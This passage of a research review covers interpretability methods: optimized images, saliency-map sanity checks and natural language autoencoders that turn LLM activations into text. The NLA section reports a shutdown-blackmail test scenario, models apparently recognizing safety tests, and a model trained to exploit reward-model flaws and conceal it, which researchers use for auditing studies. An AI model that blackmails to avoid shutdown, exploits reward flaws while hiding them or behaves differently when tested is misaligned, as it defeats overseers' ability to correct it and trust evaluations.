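| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The result for affine functions is consistent with the earlier finding that a linear unit responds most to a scaled copy of its weights, because that finding assumed a limit on the input's overall length. If we instead limit each pixel separately, every pixel goes to 0 or 1, and the sizes of the weights are lost. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty, like the limit on overall length, can make the extremes more informative.

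The theorem concerns guarantees, and functions like A and B may be rare in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues reply that they see no obvious reason why training would avoid such simple functions, but they leave the question open. The theorem also extends to the photographs that activate a unit most, so it is no reason to prefer photographs to optimized images. Only experiments on trained networks can show which are more useful.

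### Can people predict a unit from its optimized images?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that strongly or weakly excited a unit of Inception-V1, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. People were right 82% of the time with optimized images, made by a method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017. They were right 92% of the time with natural photographs, and they answered faster and with more confidence. With no examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

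So the optimized images did help, and these units are more predictable than the worst case allows. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict their theorem, because people can be right about one unit and wrong about another with the same extremes, and can't know in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

The advantage of natural photographs did not depend on expertise or on how many images people saw. In a second experiment with 23 people, those familiar with image networks did no better than others. With one example per unit, accuracy was 65% for optimized images and 73% for natural ones. Using units that Olah and colleagues had presented as especially interpretable made no significant difference.

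Natural examples may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural. Borowski and colleagues answer that people use these explanations to understand how networks respond to natural images. But people could also choose correctly for the wrong reason. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will usually pick the right photograph. Olah and colleagues had argued that optimization avoids this problem by separating what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it.

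Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered a different part of each with a square patch. People had to choose the copy that would excite the unit more. For example, someone who knew that the unit responded to eyes should have chosen the copy with visible eyes.

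People were right 68% of the time with optimized images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of examples, including natural photographs, and 60% with no examples. Always choosing the copy with the main object least covered would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants. Optimized images thus gave people no measurable advantage over other kinds of examples in the kind of task they were supposed to be best for.

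Supporters of optimized images, including Olah and colleagues, recommend combining them with dataset examples and other methods, and Geirhos and colleagues agree. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a combination of five natural photographs and four optimized images, but it worked no better than either kind alone. Comparing the two kinds can nonetheless reveal differences. *Probing the Probes*, which still used the 2017 method, found that optimized images for six concepts were consistent with the photographs that best matched those concepts. However, both kinds of image represent only the strongest responses, so their agreement provides little evidence about more typical ones.

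Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, and collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image networks. Natural examples helped people more than optimized images in every network where they compared the two. When the test photographs came from the very ends of a unit's range, people were right about 80% of the time with natural examples. They then tested two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and fell close to chance with optimized images.

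This is a serious limitation, because most photographs a network processes are less extreme than that. It also suggests that the problem the theorem raises about the rest of the function is relevant to real units. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a more direct connection by testing whether units that behave more linearly are easier to understand. Across 84 units, people did somewhat better when the gradient changed direction less during the first steps of the search (correlation −0.36). Another measure of linearity had no relation to people's accuracy, so the evidence is preliminary.

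### Showing the images to an animal

When researchers optimize an image for an artificial unit, they can see immediately that it excites the unit, because the search measures the unit's own response. Neuroscientists can instead optimize an image for a model of a neuron, then show it to the animal to test whether the neuron responds as predicted. The prediction can be wrong because a model that has learned to predict responses to photographs may also respond strongly to an artificial pattern that does not excite the neuron.

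In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) showed five mice 5,000 photographs each on the first day and recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each mouse's primary visual cortex, V1. They trained a network to predict the responses and used it overnight to generate the most exciting image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. On the following days, they showed these images to the same mice, with brightness and contrast matched to those of the other test images.

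The table compares the neurons' responses to their optimized images with their responses to four alternatives. The first row covers all five mice, and the other rows cover one mouse. A Gabor pattern is a small patch of blurred stripes, the pattern V1 neurons are traditionally said to prefer.

| Alternative image | Neurons that preferred the optimized image | Significantly preferred it | Significantly preferred the alternative |
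|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch from 5,000 new photographs | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph containing that patch | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

These are normalized responses from calcium imaging, which tracks a neuron's activity through fluorescence, so they don't give firing rates. The team had also chosen neurons that responded reliably and that the models predicted reasonably well. Still, the models made correct predictions about images unlike their training photographs. The optimized images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and the best natural patches looked strikingly similar. For these neurons at least, the optimized images were not just artifacts of the search.

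An image that strongly excites a neuron can still be a poor guide to how the neuron responds to other images. Walker and colleagues also used each optimized image as a linear filter, predicting a stronger response the more closely a picture matched it. These predictions were worse than those from the linear model's image, even though the optimized image excited the neurons more. A neuron's response to a picture is therefore not simply a measure of how closely the picture matches its optimized image.

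The search also produced nearly the same image from different starting points, which Walker and colleagues took as a sign that the selected neurons had few obvious invariances. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later looked for invariances directly, using the same kind of experiment to find how an image can vary while still exciting a V1 neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* examined V1 and V4, a later visual area, in macaques. Its title indicates that a neuron can be selective for two features, in which case a single most exciting image may leave out one of them.

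### One neuron, two image generators

Teams led by Pouya Bashivan and Carlos Ponce also published experiments of this kind in 2019. *XDream* describes an approach that uses the recorded neuron itself instead of a model of it. An image generator generates a set of pictures, the neuron's response to each picture serves as its score, and an evolutionary algorithm uses the scores to choose the next set. This avoids errors in a model of the neuron, but the search can find only pictures that the generator can produce.

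In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) measured the effect of that limit by running two generators at once for the same recording site in a macaque's brain. They used DeePSim, which tends to produce textures without whole objects, and BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. At one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), a later stage of visual processing, the search with DeePSim ended at a brown curved surface and the search with BigGAN ended at a birdlike creature on grass. The site responded about equally strongly to both.

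Someone with only the second picture might have concluded that the site responds to birds. The two pictures shared a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck, and Wang and Ponce argue that neurons in this area respond to such local features. To test this more generally, they estimated a map for each picture of the parts most closely related to the response. The median correlation between maps was 0.13 for pictures from the same site and 0.004 for pictures from different sites. This supports their view, but the overlap is small.

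The generators' success also depended on the brain area. The table shows how often each search significantly increased a site's activity.

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A failed search may therefore mean only that the generator can't produce the images that activate the neuron most strongly. Wang and Ponce made the same comparison for units in artificial image networks. The texture generator produced higher activations on average in every layer they tested, including the last, where each unit represents a class of object. A researcher who used only the object generator would get a realistic picture of an object and miss the textures that activate the unit more.

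## Do heat maps over the input show what the model computed?

Unlike an optimized image, a heat map is meant to explain a unit's response to one ordinary input. The unit can be an internal feature, but most research has used a classifier's output for a class such as "cat".

### Slopes and differences from a reference

A single backward pass through the layers gives all the slopes ∂f/∂xⱼ that make up a plain gradient map.

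Integrated gradients compares the input x with a reference input r, often a black image. It averages the slope along the straight line from r to x and multiplies the average by the change in xⱼ:

score of xⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(r + α(x − r)) dα

Suppose f = min(x₁, 1) + 0.1x₂, so that x₁ has no further effect once it reaches 1. For the input (2, 2) and the reference (0, 0), the scores are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
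|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.2 |

The slope for x₁ is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages ½, and the score of x₁ is 2 × ½ = 1. The gradient map marks only x₂, while integrated gradients marks mainly x₁. Both are correct, because a small change to x₁ at this input has no effect, but x₁ contributes 1 of the 1.2 by which the output exceeds its value at the reference. With (2, 0) as the reference, the score of x₁ would be 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of heat maps to unstated choices, such as the reference.

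### Changing the backward pass

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like noise. Two popular methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, produce cleaner maps by changing the backward pass at each rectifier (ReLU). In the forward pass, a rectifier replaces negative values with zero. The ordinary gradient passes a signal back through a rectifier only if the forward value there was positive. Deconvolution ignores the forward value and passes back only positive signals. Guided backpropagation passes back a signal only if both the signal and the forward value are positive.

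| Forward value | Backward signal | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting maps often show crisp outlines of objects. But the scores are no longer slopes of the unit's activation, so we need separate evidence that they describe the unit.

### Scrambling the network

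In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a control experiment on these methods. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the input. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

| Method | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
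| Gradient | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM, a coarse map based on the last convolutional layer | Map changed |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | Signs changed almost at once, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM | No change |

The object stays visible in the third row because these methods multiply the slope by the input or by the input's difference from the reference. In a picture of a white digit on black, with a black reference, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network computes, so the digit shows up even if the slopes are random.

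In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit. The team also found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures very similar to some of these maps.

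The "no change" result for guided backpropagation is partly a mistake. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were scrambled. But in their own tests, the maps still didn't change when they scrambled the last layer, which determines the network's prediction.

### Why the outlines survive

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image when a simple convolutional network has random weights and enough filters. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies to every patch of the image.

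In a simple example, many filters with random weights (mean 0, standard deviation 1) are applied to a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0). A filter is active on this patch if its first weight is positive. Among active filters, the first weight averages about 0.8 and the second averages 0, so the average active filter is a scaled copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation sums the active filters using only positive multipliers, so it reproduces the patch up to scale. The plain gradient also uses negative multipliers, which are as common as positive ones in a random network, so its sum is noise.

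Guided backpropagation redraws the input image because the network's filters are small. When each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colors, about a thousand filters are enough for a close copy. In a random network where each hidden unit received the whole image, guided backpropagation produced noise even with 4,096 hidden units. Deconvolution also redraws the image, though less exactly, if the network has max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small region.

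When a network is trained, guided backpropagation and deconvolution redraw only part of the image, because the network's filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. But the class has little effect on which patches are redrawn. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution stayed almost the same.

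Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in methods that pass only positive scores from layer to layer, including some versions of LRP. Suppose a layer has two units, and each passes 60% of its score to the matching unit below and 40% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts as (1, 0) and one of "dog" as (0, 1). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). They prove that, under mild conditions, passing scores through many such layers leads to the same pattern whatever the starting scores. For a photograph containing both a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gave almost identical maps for the two.

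To measure this, they sent random signals backward from the last layer and compared the results at the first layer. Most of the altered methods produced nearly the same pattern from different signals, usually with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were the basic LRP rule, which amounts to gradient times input in these networks, and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value on a reference input and lets positive and negative scores mix.

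PatternNet and PatternAttribution also lost the information from later layers, although they had scored close to 1 in the tests with known suppressors. For PatternNet, this loss may be desirable if the aim is to recover the signal in the data, but it makes the map a poor explanation of why the network chose one class over another.

### Objections to the randomization tests

A map can also stay the same between a trained network and a random one because the correct map is the same for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map should highlight it for almost any network. They designed tasks in which the maps for the trained and random networks should differ. In one, each image placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined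 the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, which is compatible with the theory because training can teach the convolutional filters to ignore baboons. The results are mostly example pictures, and the team did not test whether the map changes for a different class in the same image, which is where the method fails.

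Binder, Weber and colleagues argue against using the tests to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). A common measure of similarity between two maps is lowest when the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that produced random scores would do very well on the tests. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their success.

Binder and colleagues add that scrambling the top layers of a network should leave part of a good heat map intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can make that surface affect the output. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so scrambling one layer may barely change the output. Binder and colleagues also cite an early reply to the tests, which found that integrated gradients pass if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores.

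In their own experiment, they covered parts of images with blurred patches, following each map's order, and measured how the classifier's output changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient and integrated gradients. This is good evidence that these maps mark regions that matter. But a map of an object's outline could do well for almost any classifier, since covering the object usually makes them all perform worse. Sixt and colleagues also mention a test that retrains the network after removing the marked pixels, in which guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse than a random map.

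These objections make the test unsuitable for ranking methods, but they don't justify a map that stays the same when the predicted class changes. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests interpreting such maps as showing what input information the network uses, not as scores for pixels. This weaker interpretation may explain why researchers have successfully used the maps to detect spurious correlations.

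### Right about the brain or right about the decoder

Neuroscientists use heat maps to find out which parts of the brain a decoder relies on. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, tested nine methods on brain scans from three experiments. In one experiment, people moved a hand, a foot or the tongue. The decoders identified the right condition 85% to 96% of the time.

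The team compared the maps with a standard statistical analysis, which is meant to find every voxel whose activity is associated with a condition. They also set the highest-scoring voxels to zero and recorded how many it took before the decoder did no better than guessing. This number should be smaller for a more faithful map.

| Methods | Agreement with the standard analysis | Faithfulness to the decoder |
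|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input), guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Higher | Lower |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, LRP, gradient times input | Lower | Higher |

Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Neighboring voxels carry similar signals, so a decoder may need only a few of them. If three voxels respond identically to tongue movements and the decoder uses only one, a map of the brain's response should mark all three, while a map of what the decoder uses should mark only that one.

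Redundancy doesn't fully explain the results, because the gradient is also zero for a voxel that the decoder ignores. The removal test may account for some of the difference. Suppose a decoder computes 3x₁ + x₂ and the voxels' values are 0.1 and 2. The gradient ranks x₁ first, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 0.3, compared with 2 for x₂. Gradient times input gives exactly these drops, so a test that sets voxels to zero favors it. The methods in the second row are therefore more faithful at predicting the effect of removing activity, which can differ from the effect of a small change.

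Guided backpropagation passed both randomization tests in this study. One possible reason is that these decoders had only 8 or 16 filters per layer, probably too few to redraw the input.

An accurate decoder can still produce a poor map of the brain. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) compared maps with the activity that actually distinguished the conditions. They knew this activity for artificial data and estimated it for real scans. Map quality varied widely between models that decoded about equally well. Training the models to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the input improved the maps. Haufe and colleagues stress that a map can be faithful to the model and still highlight suppressor variables, which carry no information about the condition.

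### What attribution scores can't guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the reference inputs. It is linear if, for any model that sums separate functions of each input variable, each variable gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

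A single input, x, is enough to illustrate the theorem. Let the reference be 0 and the current value 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises steadily from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs are 0 at the reference and 1 at the current value, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models. But raising x slightly above 1 would increase A's output and decrease B's.

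Someone who sees only the score can't tell these models apart, so any rule that uses it to detect falling outputs and is right about B 90% of the time would be wrong about A 90% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any behavior near the current input, as long as the reference is far enough away and the model can come from a fairly rich class, such as ordinary neural networks. So a positive score doesn't imply that raising an input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect.

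Like the theorem about optimized images, this one concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. The team therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, no method did much better than chance, but the test covered only single pixels, and a map might still show something about larger regions.

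*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another reason to score regions. It proves that when inputs are correlated, scoring each input separately can fail even for very simple functions, but scoring groups of inputs can succeed.

Several uses of heat maps remain valid under the theorem. If the model is linear, the scores show how it will respond to changes in the input. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. Integrated gradients still divides the difference between the model's outputs on the actual and reference inputs among the input features.

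For other questions, researchers can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten pixels for a watermark's influence with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together.

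The theorem extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which would include tokens. To find out whether a language model's "guilt" feature depends on the word "sorry" in a passage, it is therefore safer to replace the word with several alternatives and measure the feature each time than to rely on a heat map that highlights it.

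## Can a written description reproduce an activation and still be false?

Unlike a heat map, which can only mark parts of an input, text can describe anything, including a plan or a belief. Three kinds of system turn a language model's activations into text.

Patchscopes and SelfIE insert an activation into a new prompt, such as "The name of the city is", in place of a word's usual representation. A copy of the model then continues the prompt.

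LatentQA and activation oracles train a language model to answer questions about activations. Researchers already know the answers to the training questions, for example because they wrote the instructions followed by the model that produced the activations.

NLAs don't need known answers. They learn by turning an activation into a text and the text back into an activation.

### From an activation to a text and back

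Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The verbalizer is a full copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of one token, and it writes four or five short passages. If h is the original activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h, training minimizes the average of

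loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The team rescales every activation to length 1 beforehand. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the loss with the loss from always guessing the mean activation:

FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average loss when guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an average loss of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Training is unstable if both parts start as plain copies, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The team therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts that broke off at random points and asked it to summarize what a language model must be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. After this first stage, the FVE was 0.3 to 0.4.

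The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions, each description gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is lower, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it wrote after the first stage. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

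The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended up producing garbled text even as the FVE rose. The finished NLAs produce readable English because of the summaries and the penalty. The team also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording.

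### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

An experiment with a rhyme gives evidence that NLAs can pick up something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any rhyme, the verbalizer's description was already about a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They converted the old and new versions into activations and added the difference, Δ, to the model's real activation at that position:

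h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense. The team also replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when done at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

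The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might only have made words about mice more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when the team added a random vector. But the behavior was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

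*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes a weaker interpretation of this result. The added vector may work like a new sentence in the prompt, stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the model responds to this information, but not that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

### Signs that a model recognizes a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them and changes its behavior. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined and didn't mention suspecting a test in its written reasoning, but the verbalizer's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

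To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts. A transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives rates of 16% in a test of destructive coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in real conversations.

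Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is in a test, so the team made three comparisons in which such a belief should vary:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests against real use | Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of these, the model never mentioned a test. |
| Adding or subtracting a vector associated with being tested | Measured awareness rose or fell as predicted on all six tests. |
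| Rewriting test prompts to sound more realistic | Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven tests, though several differences were within the noise. |

The blackmail test was an exception, because the model mentioned its suspicions in more transcripts than the NLA measure flagged. A sample of fifty random tokens can miss a short passage in a long answer, but the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statements didn't mention a test either.

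The percentages also don't estimate how often the model believes it is in a test. If one description in 1,000 referred to a test by mistake, and these mistakes were independent, the measure would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

The three comparisons are good evidence that something in the activations differs between tests and real use. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, they don't establish that the difference is a belief. A state that represented artificial wording or benchmark formatting would differ in the same way, and a verbalizer might still describe it as suspicion.

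### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help find out why a model misbehaves. It had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then questioned the model to try to find the motive behind its odd habits.

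Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that labeled this a known bias of reward models.

The result depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual habits but not the motive behind them. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data, but gave no advantage to agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training. Those agents often found the invented documents almost immediately.

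### How many of the claims are true?

The same descriptions contain many errors. For the couplet, the verbalizer quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA against the source texts, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% about other details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

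*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for openly available models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. Another judge was given only the description, answered questions about the source text, and chose the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

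| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly | Continuation chosen correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A mostly false description can still be useful. In one example, the source text said that the real name of a singer called Jonn Hart was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained three invented names, but a reader could still learn from it that the text was about someone's real name.

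The descriptions also contain some specific information. Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who lent the book. They divided the probability it assigned to the correct answer when shown the right description by the probability it assigned to that answer when shown the description of the other text. In NLAs they trained themselves, the typical ratio was between 1.8 and 3 after the first stage of training and rose to between 3.3 and 11 within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

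Over the same training, the descriptions became less accurate. Across checkpoints, the FVE correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that combines unsupported claims and writing defects. Both could rise because training continues, so the correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more errors. In Anthropic's NLAs for Claude, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Neither result suggests that training for reconstruction gradually removes false claims.

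### Starting from false statements

Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment that tested how much an NLA depends on the summaries it starts from. The researchers asked Claude to write false statements instead of the usual summaries, then trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way. They compared it with an NLA that started from ordinary summaries:

| Starting summaries | FVE after first stage | Final FVE | Plausible claims after first stage | Plausible claims at the end |
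|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

For the NLA that started from false statements, 99.3% of claims were implausible, meaning they did not fit the source text. It still rebuilt the activations almost as well as the other NLA.

However, Claude had usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made up everything else. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which is about the last token, and the resulting NLA still reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words may therefore account for most of the reconstruction. False claims can also help if they vary consistently with the text, because the reconstructor can learn which activations they go with.

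Training does remove falsehoods that don't help reproduce the activation. In another version, every starting summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every activation.

These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more accurate claims at an FVE of only 0.61, which is further evidence that FVE is a poor measure of accuracy.

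### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a general reason for these results. Suppose an activation is described as occurring on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those example words may be enough to identify the activation, so the claim about what it does could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

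A description can reproduce an activation and still be false because the loss depends on the text z only through the estimate AR(z). Two texts that lead to the same estimate get the same score, even if one is true and the other false. Many descriptions can therefore fit the same activation, just as many inputs can. An extra clause that moves the estimate closer to the activation h raises the verbalizer's reward whether or not the clause is true.

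True claims still help on average. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, deleting a true one harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. We'd expect this if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, since true claims are usually closest.

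Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully. The reconstructor of a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B scored how well each description matched an activation. The activation's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in the description, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

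Geometry explains why one false word matters so little. The reconstructed activation already points about 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras' theorem, which is nearly exact for such small angles, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The altered descriptions, which were false but used nearly the same words, increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the error was more sensitive to rewording than to false claims.

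The 60.2% may be too low, because the test assumes that the original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims in a released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted. Denamganaï may therefore have sometimes compared two false claims, which would push the result toward 50%.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA by replacing each with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction clearly worse. The true share is probably higher, since the same kind of test often missed a topic that the activation was known to contain. Masking the important words in a description ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction depends much more on the general subject than on individual facts.

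Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes in which every fact was known. In all five ordinary runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. In a hypothetical case, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn that "mirror" meant a lamp. Changing the word to "lamp" would make the description true but the reconstruction worse. A reconstructor trained separately from the pair mostly didn't respond to these codes, though it still responded to true claims. Paraphrasing might not expose such a code, because the reconstructor might respond the same way to a translation of "mirror", which would also be false.

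### Knowledge that comes from the verbalizer

A verbalizer is a language model, so it can fill gaps with facts it already knows. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined this in Patchscopes and in a question-answering model trained on the LatentQA data. They started with common tests, which ask for facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the question-answering model averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when it saw only the input text and the question. A good score on these tests is therefore not evidence that a method extracts anything from an activation beyond what the input text contains.

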